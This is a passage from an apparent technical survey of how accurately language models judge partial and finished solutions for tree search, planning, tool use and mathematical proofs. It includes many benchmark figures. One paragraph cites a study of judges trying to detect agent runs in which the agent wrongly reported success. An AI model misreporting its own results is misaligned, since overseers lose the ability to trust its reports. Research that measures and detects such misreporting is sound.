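This helps explain where tree search has worked well. Wei and colleagues recommend it mainly for tasks with a reliable test of the finished answer or a highly accurate judge, and give mathematics and programming as typical cases. Papers on methods based on Monte Carlo tree search routinely report gains of 10–40% in these fields over writing a single answer.

### How accurate a judge had to be in 2024

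In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) asked how good a judge must be for tree search to be worth the extra computation. In their tests, CodeLlama-13B wrote SQL queries to answer database questions from Spider and Bird, and short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

The simplest method, re-ranking, had the model write five complete programs and selected the one the judge scored highest. In the tree search, the model extended a program by one clause or line at a time. To score an unfinished program, the search had the model complete it in several ways and used the highest score the judge gave any completion. A third method repeatedly revised a complete program.

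They first simulated judges of known accuracy. Each judge compared a program's result with the correct one and calculated a score s between 0 and 1, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search was the worst of the three methods at every accuracy up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake the others. Even with a perfect judge, it beat re-ranking only modestly on the database questions, scoring 76.2% against 71.0% on Spider and 29.3% against 27.0% on Bird.

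Real judges were then measured on pairs of programs, one right and one wrong. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the right program got the higher score. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
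| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

With these judges, tree search never beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin. The best result on Spider was 70.3%, from re-ranking, and tree search with the same judge scored 67.5%. When the judge overrated an unfinished program, the search committed to it and hardly explored anything else. The alternatives were in effect falsely pruned, even though they were still in the queue. GPT-4 Turbo was accurate enough on GSM8K that tree search might have beaten re-ranking, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full searches because of its price.

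Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking. On Bird, it took 296 to 405 seconds per question, compared with 17 to 24 for re-ranking. Most of the extra time went into completing unfinished programs so that the judge could score them. Rejecting programs that crashed cut the longest time from 405 seconds to 263.

The 90% threshold is a rough guide at best. A simulated judge with τ = 0.9 that gives only scores of 1 and 0 ranks the right program higher in 81% of pairs, ties in 18% and ranks it lower in 1%, so the simulated and measured accuracies match only if a tie counts as half a success. The simulation also made errors in both directions, so it can't separate the harm from false prunes and false passes. The judge saw only completed programs, but a validator has to judge unfinished ones, which the models struggled to do in a preliminary study. Much stronger models have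 since replaced all of these judges, so the measured accuracies are out of date, but the dependence on accuracy and the extra computation needed for searching are not specific to those models.

### Searches since 2025

Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, reused the Spider questions and the same framework to test a newer kind of judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before its verdict. The study used only re-ranking, so it did not retest the 90% threshold. CodeLlama-13B ranked pairs better than the small reasoning model (58.4% against 51.3%), but the reasoning model did better on yes-or-no verdicts on individual programs, scoring 58.7 out of 100 against 37.1. Four other models without written reasoning also scored 37.1, which is what a judge gets by giving every program the same answer. A validator that did this would keep every branch or drop every branch.

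*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* is the closest later test of tree search itself. It used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its process reward model on 23 mathematical reasoning problems. None of the tree searches outperformed best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete solutions and the scorer picks one, although the searches used more compute. In best-of-N, the scorer judges only complete solutions, so a scoring error can't end a solution early.

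*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* traced failed searches to the step at which they went wrong. In each round, the program generated 64 partial solutions and kept the 8 that a trained value model scored highest. The researchers had the language model complete each candidate 4 or 16 times and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the program dropped every viable candidate at some step. In the rest, the language model did not produce a viable candidate at some step. The labels are imperfect, since a wrong partial solution can reach the right answer by luck and a viable one can fail 16 times, but dropping viable candidates was still clearly the main cause of failure.

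This also explains why these searches fell behind independent attempts as the sample grew. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, guided search with one sample found a right answer 7 percentage points more often than a single independent attempt. With 32 samples, it was 24 points behind. One bad selection in a guided search can remove the partial solutions that many later solutions would have built on, which can't happen when attempts are independent. The comparison counts a problem as solved if any sample is right, so someone using independent attempts would still need a way to recognize the right one.

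Joo and Klabjan describe how larger searches can increase the risk of losing the solution. If each dead-end candidate has an independent 3% chance of outscoring the only viable one, the chance that at least one does is 26% with 10 candidates and 84% with 60. A program that keeps only the top candidate then loses the solution. A program that keeps eight loses it only if at least eight dead ends outscore the viable candidate, which is much less likely if the errors are independent. But similar candidates tend to share errors, so a scorer that overrates one of them may overrate all eight. Joo and Klabjan therefore select candidates that have high scores and differ from one another. This improved guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining the scorer, and it beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings.

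## How often models misjudge plans and constraints

Whether a search can safely prune on a language model's verdicts depends on how often the model rejects good states and accepts bad ones. Both rates are easiest to measure on planning and constraint problems, where a program can supply the correct verdict. The best-known figures come from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the figures are out of date, but they show how much the two rates can vary from one problem to another.

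### GPT-4 as a judge of finished solutions

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to solve 100 random Blocksworld problems and check its own plans. One prompt asked for a plan, and a second asked the same model whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. The loop ended when the model approved a plan or after 15 attempts. They then ran the last plan through VAL, which tests each action's preconditions in turn, and compared VAL's verdict with GPT-4's.

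| | Valid plans (55) | Invalid plans (45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted | 54 | 38 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 1 | 7 |

GPT-4 accepted 84% of the invalid plans in this sample and rejected only 2% of the valid ones. But the sample makes GPT-4 look more lenient than it was, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan. The loop took 3.48 attempts per problem on average, so GPT-4 gave about 348 verdicts. About 248 of those were rejections of earlier plans, which the table leaves out. If all of those plans were invalid, GPT-4 accepted only 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. If many of them were valid, it rejected far more than 2% of the valid plans.

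In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati measured both error rates on larger sets of proposed solutions. They added the Game of 24, graph colouring (map colouring with points and lines in place of regions and borders) and a disguised Blocksworld, in which unrelated words such as "succumb" replace the action names.

| Problem | Solutions judged | Incorrect solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
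|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 4,100 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 500 | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 500 | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 500 | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every proposed solution, whether correct or not, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. It judged 79.6% of the disguised plans correctly, but 397 of those 500 plans were wrong, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring, GPT-4 scored 72.4%, below the 76.4% such a program would have scored. The ordinary Blocksworld figures are less certain, because the error counts imply an accuracy of 82.4% but the paper reports 71.8%.

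GPT-4's written criticisms show where some of the errors came from. In graph colouring, it cited lines that were not in the graph and made false claims about the colours. In planning, it misjudged whether preconditions held. A correct calculation did not always lead to a correct verdict. Among expressions that equal 24, the model calculated 24 for 81.6% but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

Stechly and colleagues also measured how these verdicts affected the whole system on 100 problems of each kind.

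| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks its own answers | A sound program checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |

The ranges in the last column depend on how much detail the program gave about each error. When GPT-4 wrongly rejected a correct answer, it replaced that answer with another attempt, often a worse one. In graph colouring, this reduced the number of correct answers from 16 out of 100 on the first attempt to 2. Self-checking helped only in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted most of the correct plans.

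Most of the gain from the sound program came from allowing more attempts and stopping at the right one. When the researchers asked the original question again up to 15 times, without feedback, the system still solved 28% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 40% of the colouring problems.

### What carries over to unfinished solutions

All of these verdicts are about finished solutions. An unfinished plan should be easier to judge in one respect, because it contains fewer actions and does not have to reach the goal yet. A model that makes one mistake while checking a 12-step plan may make none in the first three steps.

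A search needs a verdict after every step, so the longer a correct plan is, the more likely it is to be wrongly pruned. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15.5% of correct finished Blocksworld plans. If it rejected correct unfinished plans at the same rate, and its errors were independent, only about 19% of correct ten-step plans would survive. The real figure could be higher, since early states are simpler, but the experiments do not measure this.

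They also provide no evidence about whether models can recognise dead ends. A model could judge finished colourings perfectly and still fail to notice that a partial one can't be completed.

### Updating the situation before judging

A search can make the validator's task easier by keeping track of the current situation, so that the model does not have to work it out from the whole list of steps. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested a system that does this with a language model alone:

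1. The model extracts the starting situation, the actions and the question from the problem text.
2. Before each action, it answers whether all the preconditions hold in the current situation.
3. It then writes out the new situation, with a separate call for each action.
4. After the last action, it answers the question from the final situation.

One of their test sets, ActionReasoningBench, includes questions about whether an action can be executed after a sequence of up to 19 others. It covers seven planning domains, such as moving crates between depots and assigning instruments to satellites. Wu and Liu corrected the mistakes they found in the benchmark's labels, then used the labels as the correct answers. The table gives the simple average over the seven domains, with the lowest and highest domain results in brackets.

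| Model | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% (57–95%) | 84% (74–93%) |
| GPT-4o | 81% (69–98%) | 93% (89–97%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% (77–97%) | 95% (85–100%) |

Part of the gain came from better prompting rather than from the separate calls. With two worked examples and written reasoning in a single prompt, GPT-4o averaged 86% and DeepSeek-V3 92%. Judging from the percentages, each domain had only about 35 to 42 questions, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single domains. ProRAC did worse than direct questioning on the depot problems with all three models. Wu and Liu point out that a mistake in one update can affect every later answer, which is a risk for any search that stores situations written by a model.

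Judging a single action was also easier than judging a whole sequence. On a second test set, ACPBench, DeepSeek-V3 with ProRAC correctly answered every true-or-false question about whether a single action was applicable. Its accuracy averaged 77% on questions about whole sequences, and Wu and Liu noticed that models sometimes called valid sequences invalid. These results favour asking a validator only about the newest action.

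Wu and Liu report overall accuracy, which does not show how often a model would prune a legal action. If half of the actions in a test are executable, a model with 95% accuracy could have a false-prune rate anywhere from 0 to 10%. Their error analysis gives some reason to worry about false prunes. Models sometimes failed to notice that a precondition already held, or added a precondition that the rules did not contain, and both mistakes make a legal action look illegal. Invented preconditions were most common with GPT-4o-mini, the smallest of the three models. Other errors, such as forgetting that lifting a block leaves the block beneath it clear, could lead a model to reject a legal action or accept an illegal one.

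In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), the language model translated each plan and its requirements into a formal description instead of judging the plan itself. A model checker, a program that tests whether such a description meets stated conditions, then gave the verdict. GPT-5 reached 96% accuracy this way, compared with about 52% for the older GPT-4o. Many of GPT-4o's descriptions were unusable. When the prompt included examples, 35% of GPT-4o's cases ended without a verdict, compared with 7% of GPT-5's. Some of GPT-5's descriptions passed the checker without fully matching the original plan. The 96% measures how well GPT-5 translates plans, so its direct yes-or-no verdicts could be more or less accurate.

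### Proposing a valid action and recognizing an invalid one

Many results about "planning ability" measure only how often a model proposes valid steps, and models have become much better at this since GPT-4. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without help from a planning program, had an average success rate of 97% on four sets of planning problems, including disguised Blocksworld. GPT-4 had solved 4% of the disguised problems it was given.

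A model that proposes plans well may not validate them well. A proposer needs only one plan and can choose steps it handles well, while a validator has to judge whatever it receives, including plans with one small flaw. A model can also be better at validating than at proposing. GPT-4 solved 5% of hard Game of 24 puzzles but judged 87% of proposed solutions correctly.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) measured both abilities on 50 tasks in five domains. The models read each task in ordinary English, and VAL checked whether each action was applicable against a PDDL description hidden from the models. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all older models without built-in long reasoning.

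When these models wrote complete plans, 46% to 64% of their plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, depending on the prompting method. These are errors in proposing actions rather than in judging them. In another part of the study, the models acted one step at a time, and an inapplicable action ended the attempt. Some runs added a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out.

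Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. When it was in use, the critic had wrongly approved every illegal action that ended an attempt. It saw the same history as the agent and could not look up the current situation. It did reject some proposals, and 15% of attempts ran out of their allowance of calls, compared with 0.6% without a critic. Rejecting a good proposal used up as much of the allowance as rejecting a bad one, so the number of false prunes can't be worked out from the timeouts.

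Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In one, the destination city had no truck, and in another, the goal was an impossible circular tower of blocks. The starting state of such a task is a dead end, and the models had the option of declaring the task unsolvable. They did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and more than a third of those 32 were on a single task in which the robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. On the solvable tasks, they wrongly declared the task unsolvable in one of 1,440 attempts.

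A validator with these rates would almost never discard a solvable problem, but it would cut very few dead branches. The models were allowed to declare a task unsolvable but were not asked directly whether it was. Asking directly about each state might produce more correct rejections and more false ones. Stronger reasoning may also help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognized 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

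### Checking plans for tool use

Similar preconditions apply when an agent works with software tools. It cannot update a customer record, for example, before it has found the record's identifier. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measured how long such a sequence of tool calls stays valid. For calls a₁, …, a_T, the first-error depth is

FED = the smallest k for which a₁, …, a_k is not executable,

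or T + 1 if every call works. A deterministic program replays the calls and finds this point without any language model as judge.

One study compared agents that acted one step at a time, agents that followed an unchecked plan, and agents that followed a plan after a language model had checked it for missing tools, malformed arguments and unmet preconditions. If a plan failed the check, the planner revised it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks.

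| Agent | BFCL: every call valid | BFCL: task solved | ToolSandbox: every call valid | ToolSandbox: task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 69% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 48% | 69% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 94% | 63% |

Agents with unchecked plans solved many tasks even after making an invalid call. In the most extreme case, Llama-4 Maverick solved 148 of the 200 BFCL tasks and made at least one invalid call in 138 of those 148. After a rejected call, the agent could look up the missing information and try again. A search can also recover if it prunes only the bad step and returns to the previous state, but a program that abandons the whole attempt at the first invalid call cannot.

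The check greatly increased the share of fully valid runs on these two benchmarks but showed no clear advantage on a third, where the agent handled airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. In a separate test on those tasks, the researchers kept the initial plan fixed and added a GPT-5.4 check with up to five rounds. The share of fully valid runs rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0), and the check added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's replies may make a plan made in advance outdated, but they did not test this.

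These figures measure the effect of checking and revising a plan, not the validator's own error rates. GPT-5.4 still made an invalid call in 12 of the 200 BFCL runs with checked plans. The validator may have missed the problem, or the agent may have departed from the plan. The results also do not show how many sound plans the validator sent back for revision.

### Judging what has already happened

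A validator can also check whether an action had its expected effect. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, had agents write up to five actions at once, each with an expected result, such as "The robot picks up a pear from the left counter." In simulated household tasks, the model that planned the actions also judged from a new image after each one whether the expected result had occurred. If not, the agent discarded its remaining actions and planned again.

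Two graduate students labelled 300 randomly chosen pairs of expectations and images from runs with Qwen3.6-Flash. Zhu and colleagues classed pairs from failed actions as easy, because nothing in the scene had changed, and pairs from successful actions as hard, because the model had to recognize a change and compare it with the expectation. The model judged 202 of 232 easy pairs correctly (87%) and 44 of 68 hard ones (65%).

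The model also appears to make different kinds of error on easy and hard cases. The published precision and recall, 89.38% and 87.07%, match these counts exactly if every failed action was a mismatch and every successful action went as expected. If so, the model accepted 13% of the mismatches and rejected 35% of the steps that went as planned.

A false-rejection rate of 35% would ruin a search that pruned permanently, but here a wrong rejection only made the agent plan again from its current state. Averaged over two Qwen models, agents that planned actions in batches scored 67.8 out of 100 with the checks and 56.6 without them. Agents that planned one action at a time scored 66.9 but used more tokens.

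The model ran with its reasoning mode off, and images seem to have caused much of the difficulty. When the environment described results in words, a prompted language model had at least 97% precision and 100% recall on both text benchmarks. A simple measure of similarity between the two texts did almost as well.

Judging whether a whole run succeeded can be much harder, even in text. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish runs that succeeded from runs in which the agent wrongly reported success. It scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On one benchmark, five judge models with various prompts never exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt contained the full correct specification of the task. On another, the judges treated long and complicated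 sequences of calls as a sign of success, whether or not any call had changed anything. A validator with this bias would approve branches of a search because of their length.

More specific checks can reduce false passes but also increase false rejections. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares general prompts for checking a subtask with checks that the planning model writes for each subtask. The general prompts rarely rejected correct work but often accepted failed work. The specific checks accepted less failed work but sometimes rejected correct results, especially in programming.

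Rules and language models also tend to miss different errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. In 38 records, the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A grader that looked mainly at the outcome accepted all 38, while the language models caught 95%. Using both methods helps to find bad actions, but if either one can reject an action alone, their false rejections also add up.

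### Which plans a transformer can learn to check

Measured error rates go out of date with each new model, so it would help to know whether some kinds of plan are inherently hard for language models to check. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied this mathematically for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They asked whether a transformer that learns to check short plans will also check longer ones correctly, and found that it depends on how the actions change facts.

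Let p be a fact, such as "there is a red ball in the bag". Let I be 1 if p is true at the start and 0 otherwise. Let A be the number of actions so far that make p true, and D the number that make it false.

In a *delete-free* domain, actions never make a fact false. The fact therefore holds whenever

I + A > 0.

In a *well-formed* domain, every effect of an action must change something. An action can add a red ball only if the bag has none and remove one only if it is there. Additions and removals of the same fact then have to alternate, so it holds exactly when

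I + A − D = 1.

In both cases, the model can check a precondition by counting, regardless of the order of the actions. A transformer can count by spreading its attention evenly over the text. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to check plans in all such domains, including plans that are longer and involve more objects than those in training.

Counting fails in some domains where an action may have no effect. Suppose the rules allow the model to add a red ball when one is already there, and "remove red" takes out all the red balls. Two plans for an empty bag can then contain the same actions and end differently:

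| Plan | A | D | Red ball in the bag at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| add red, add red, remove red | 2 | 1 | no |
| add red, remove red, add red | 2 | 1 | yes |

To check the next action, the model has to find the last one that affected the red balls, however far back it is. Checking is also difficult when an action's effect depends on the situation. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so a light's final state depends on whether it was switched an odd or even number of times.

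The proof uses a small formal language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the totals. If a task has such a program, a transformer that learns from short examples under idealized conditions will eventually generalize to longer ones. No such program exists for finding the last relevant change or for telling odd from even, and in earlier experiments transformers did not generalize on such tasks. Sarrof and colleagues extended the language so that a program can also match an action to a fact about the same objects without memorizing the objects' names.

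They then trained small models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed and delete-free domains, but fell as plans got longer in the version of the ball problem that allows actions without effect. In Lights Out, the models did no better than chance.

Rewriting the rules of Lights Out solved the problem. The new version split each press into several actions, one for each on/off combination of the lights it toggles. Pressing a corner light toggles that light and its two neighbours, so it became 2³ = 8 actions, each with a fixed effect. This made the domain well-formed, and the models checked longer plans perfectly. But whoever writes the plan must know the current state of the lights to name the right version of each press.

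Many planning benchmarks are well-formed, including about 70% of the domains in the learning track of a 2023 planning competition. The usual version of Blocksworld also meets the definition, since picking up or putting down a block changes every fact that the action lists. The theory therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's errors on Blocksworld, or why GPT-4 rejected 97% of correct plans when the names were disguised, since renaming doesn't change the structure of the problem. The theorems describe what a transformer could learn from suitable training on one domain, and GPT-4 had evidently not learned a method that worked regardless of the names.

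The negative results concern a model that reads the whole plan and gives its verdict at once. If the program stores the current situation after every action, as in ProRAC, the model only has to compare the next action with the stored situation, which does not get harder as the plan gets longer. It does not have to search the plan for the last change or count how many times a light was pressed. The stored situation must be correct, and a program can ensure this by applying the effects of each action if the rules are formally specified.

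## How often models misjudge steps of mathematical and written reasoning

No program can reliably check whether a step in a proof written in ordinary English follows from the previous one, although a program can check whether a block is free to move. To measure how often a model misjudges such steps, researchers therefore pay people with suitable training to mark the mistakes in each solution. This is slow, so the test sets are small, and some of the rates below come from a few dozen solutions.

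### First errors and step labels

Suppose five friends buy tickets at $12 each, get 10% off, pay a $4 booking fee and share the cost equally. A model works out each person's share in five steps:

| Step | Text | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 | yes |
| 2 | 10% of 60 is 6 | yes |
| 3 | 60 − 6 = 56 | no |
| 4 | 56 + 4 = 60 | only if step 3 is accepted |
| 5 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 | only if step 3 is accepted |

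The right answer is $11.60. In the most common test, the validator must name the first faulty step, here step 3, or reply that there is none. This avoids having to decide whether steps 4 and 5, whose own arithmetic is correct, are also wrong. Other tests require a verdict on every step and need a rule for such cases. Under the strict rule, steps 4 and 5 count as wrong because they build on 56.

Now suppose a test contains ten solutions of this kind, eight correct and two with the mistake in step 3.

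| Validator | Correct solutions judged correctly | Faulty solutions judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports an error | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% |
| Finds every error, but also rejects two correct solutions | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% |

The first validator would never prune anything. The second would cut both bad branches and a quarter of the good ones. Overall accuracy is the same, so researchers report accuracy on correct solutions, a, separately from accuracy on faulty ones, b. They often combine the two into a score they call F1:

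F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The first validator has an F1 score of 0 and the second 0.86. F1 helps identify a validator that gives every solution the same verdict, but it weights both kinds of error equally, and a search should usually weight them differently.

Suppose the first error in a solution is at step 3. A validator that answers "step 4" or "no error" has accepted the bad step, while one that answers "step 2" has rejected a correct partial solution. Most published scores count both as misses without distinguishing them.

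### From school problems to olympiad proofs

ProcessBench, a test set from 2024, uses the first-error question. Experts labelled solutions that 12 language models had written to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. The average score hides how much the result depends on difficulty. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, give both accuracies for the open model Llama-3.3-70B on its four parts and on a harder set, Hard2Verify:

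| Problems | Correct solutions accepted | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 96.9% | 68.6% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 94.3% | 46.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 93.2% | 32.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 88.0% | 29.0% |
| Hard2Verify | 88.1% | 4.4% |

As the problems got harder, the model went on accepting most correct solutions but found fewer and fewer of the errors.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs in numbered steps, and the paper keeps 200 of these proofs, with 1,860 steps in total. Most of the problems require an argument rather than a number, so a validator can't simply compare the result with a memorized answer.

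The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and all had the official solutions for reference. One annotator graded each proof, which then went through three rounds of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average. A step passed only if it followed from earlier correct steps and any theorem it cited applied. A proof by cases failed if it left out a case. The annotators also used the strict rule for steps that build on a mistake. In total, 780 steps failed.

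The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 proofs were correct throughout and 158 were not. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 validators, including these six:

| Validator | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected | Correct proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 88.1% | 79.7% |
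| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 97.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 97.6% | 16.5% |

The weaker validators accepted nearly everything. One proof made a general claim but established it only for a single input value, and an open model from ByteDance approved the step without mentioning the gap. Trained scorers had the same problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the first-error question here.

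Rejecting a faulty proof is also easier than finding its mistake. When GPT-5 judged every step, it rejected 148 of the 158 faulty proofs, but the first step it rejected was the one with the mistake in only 107 of them.

A higher reasoning setting raised gpt-oss-120B's combined score on single steps from 61 to 75. Majority votes over up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain.

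### Newer models and other subjects

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, ran newer models on ProcessBench. With extended reasoning, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1, not far above the 78.3 of the older process reward model. Their lead was much larger on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems that Sun and colleagues collected, each labelled by three people. Across the nine subjects, the process reward model averaged 37.4, while Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 64.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9.

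They also published what most benchmarks leave out, namely whether a model that misjudged a faulty solution had objected too early or missed the mistake. These figures are for models with extended reasoning switched off:

| Validator | Named the right step | Rejected an earlier, correct step | Let the faulty step through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 51% | 24% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46% | 26% | 28% |
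| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 27% | 17% | 57% |

In 42% of the faulty solutions, GPT-5.5 would have ended the branch before the first error. It also rejected about 31% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 13% for Gemini-3.8-flash. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average score from 50.1 to 58.9, so it probably also reduces these mistaken rejections.

Some of the early objections may have been reasonable. All three annotators agreed on only 63.5% of the faulty solutions to one set of mixed logic problems, and a step that two of them accepted may have a real weakness. But disagreement among annotators is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 objected early so much more often than Gemini-3.8-flash, since both models judged the same solutions.

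### Strictness as a setting inside the model

Zhou and colleagues call a validator's general tendency to accept or reject its *strictness*. They looked for it in the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer. A model checking a solution usually writes one paragraph about each step, separated by blank lines. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made mistakes, these paragraphs often did little checking. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the model approved it without redoing the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's verdict was already partly determined at the blank line, before it had written anything about the step.

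They tested this as follows:

1. They had the model check each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions for which it sometimes found the error and sometimes approved everything.
2. They recorded the activations at the blank line just before the paragraph about the faulty step.
3. They averaged these activations separately for the correct rejections and the false acceptances, and took the difference:

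   d = (average before correct rejections) − (average before false acceptances)

4. While the model checked new solutions, they added a multiple of d to its activations at every blank line.

A second direction, built in the same way from 500 correct solutions, pointed towards leniency.

On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the strict direction removed up to a third of the model's approvals of faulty solutions, and the lenient direction removed up to 56.5% of its rejections of correct ones. With the strict direction added, the model recalculated the sum above and got x + 59. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. However, when applied everywhere, each direction reduced one type of error but increased the other, as moving a threshold does.

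To reduce both errors, the program has to choose between the strict and lenient directions for each solution. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the activations whether a solution was correct. The program then added the strict direction for solutions predicted to be wrong and the lenient one for those predicted to be right, and made no change when the prediction was uncertain. It also skipped blank lines where the activations already pointed in the intended direction. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with a majority vote on Hard2Verify, using Qwen3-8B and FARE-20B, a model trained for evaluation.

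| Validator | Method | Correct proofs accepted | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B | one answer | 76.2% | 28.5% |
| FARE-20B | majority of eight | 87.3% | 28.3% |
| FARE-20B | steered | 81.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | one answer | 78.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | majority of eight | 92.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | steered | 76.2% | 21.5% |

Steering had a higher F1 than voting for both models because it found more errors. Voting found hardly any additional errors, but it cut the share of correct proofs that Qwen3-8B rejected from 21.4% to 7.9%. Voting might therefore be better for a search in which false prunes do the most harm, though its eight answers take about seven times as much computation as steering. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which users of closed models do not have.

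### Rewriting a proof before checking it

Another way to change a validator's errors is to give it a text that is easier to check. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a language model divide each proof into short modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The text stays in ordinary mathematical language, so the method also works in fields that proof assistants such as Lean do not yet cover, but no program guarantees the result. The procedure has four stages:

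1. The model rewrites the proof as modules and compares the new version with the original.
2. It checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results the module relies on are true.
3. It reviews the objections, discards the unimportant ones, and works out which steps of the original proof they affect.
4. The program repeats all this up to eight times and marks a step as faulty if any run does.

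One olympiad proof showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In the rewritten proof, the two statements were next to each other, and the model detected the difference.

The method did not improve GPT-5.4 mini's recall on Hard2Verify. After eight runs, the model had found around 90% of the faulty steps both with the method and when asked directly. With the method, however, it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

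Recall improved on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' writers had later corrected. Checking the rewritten versions found more of these errors at every number of runs, with fewer objections that matched no known error. Even so, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs and raised several unmatched objections per paper, although some of those may be real errors that nobody has reported. On 16 research proofs with detailed referees' reports, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in one run with the method and 54% without it. Precision was nearly equal, with 77% and 76% of its objections correct. The proofs contained only 24 errors, so the difference in recall amounts to about three errors.

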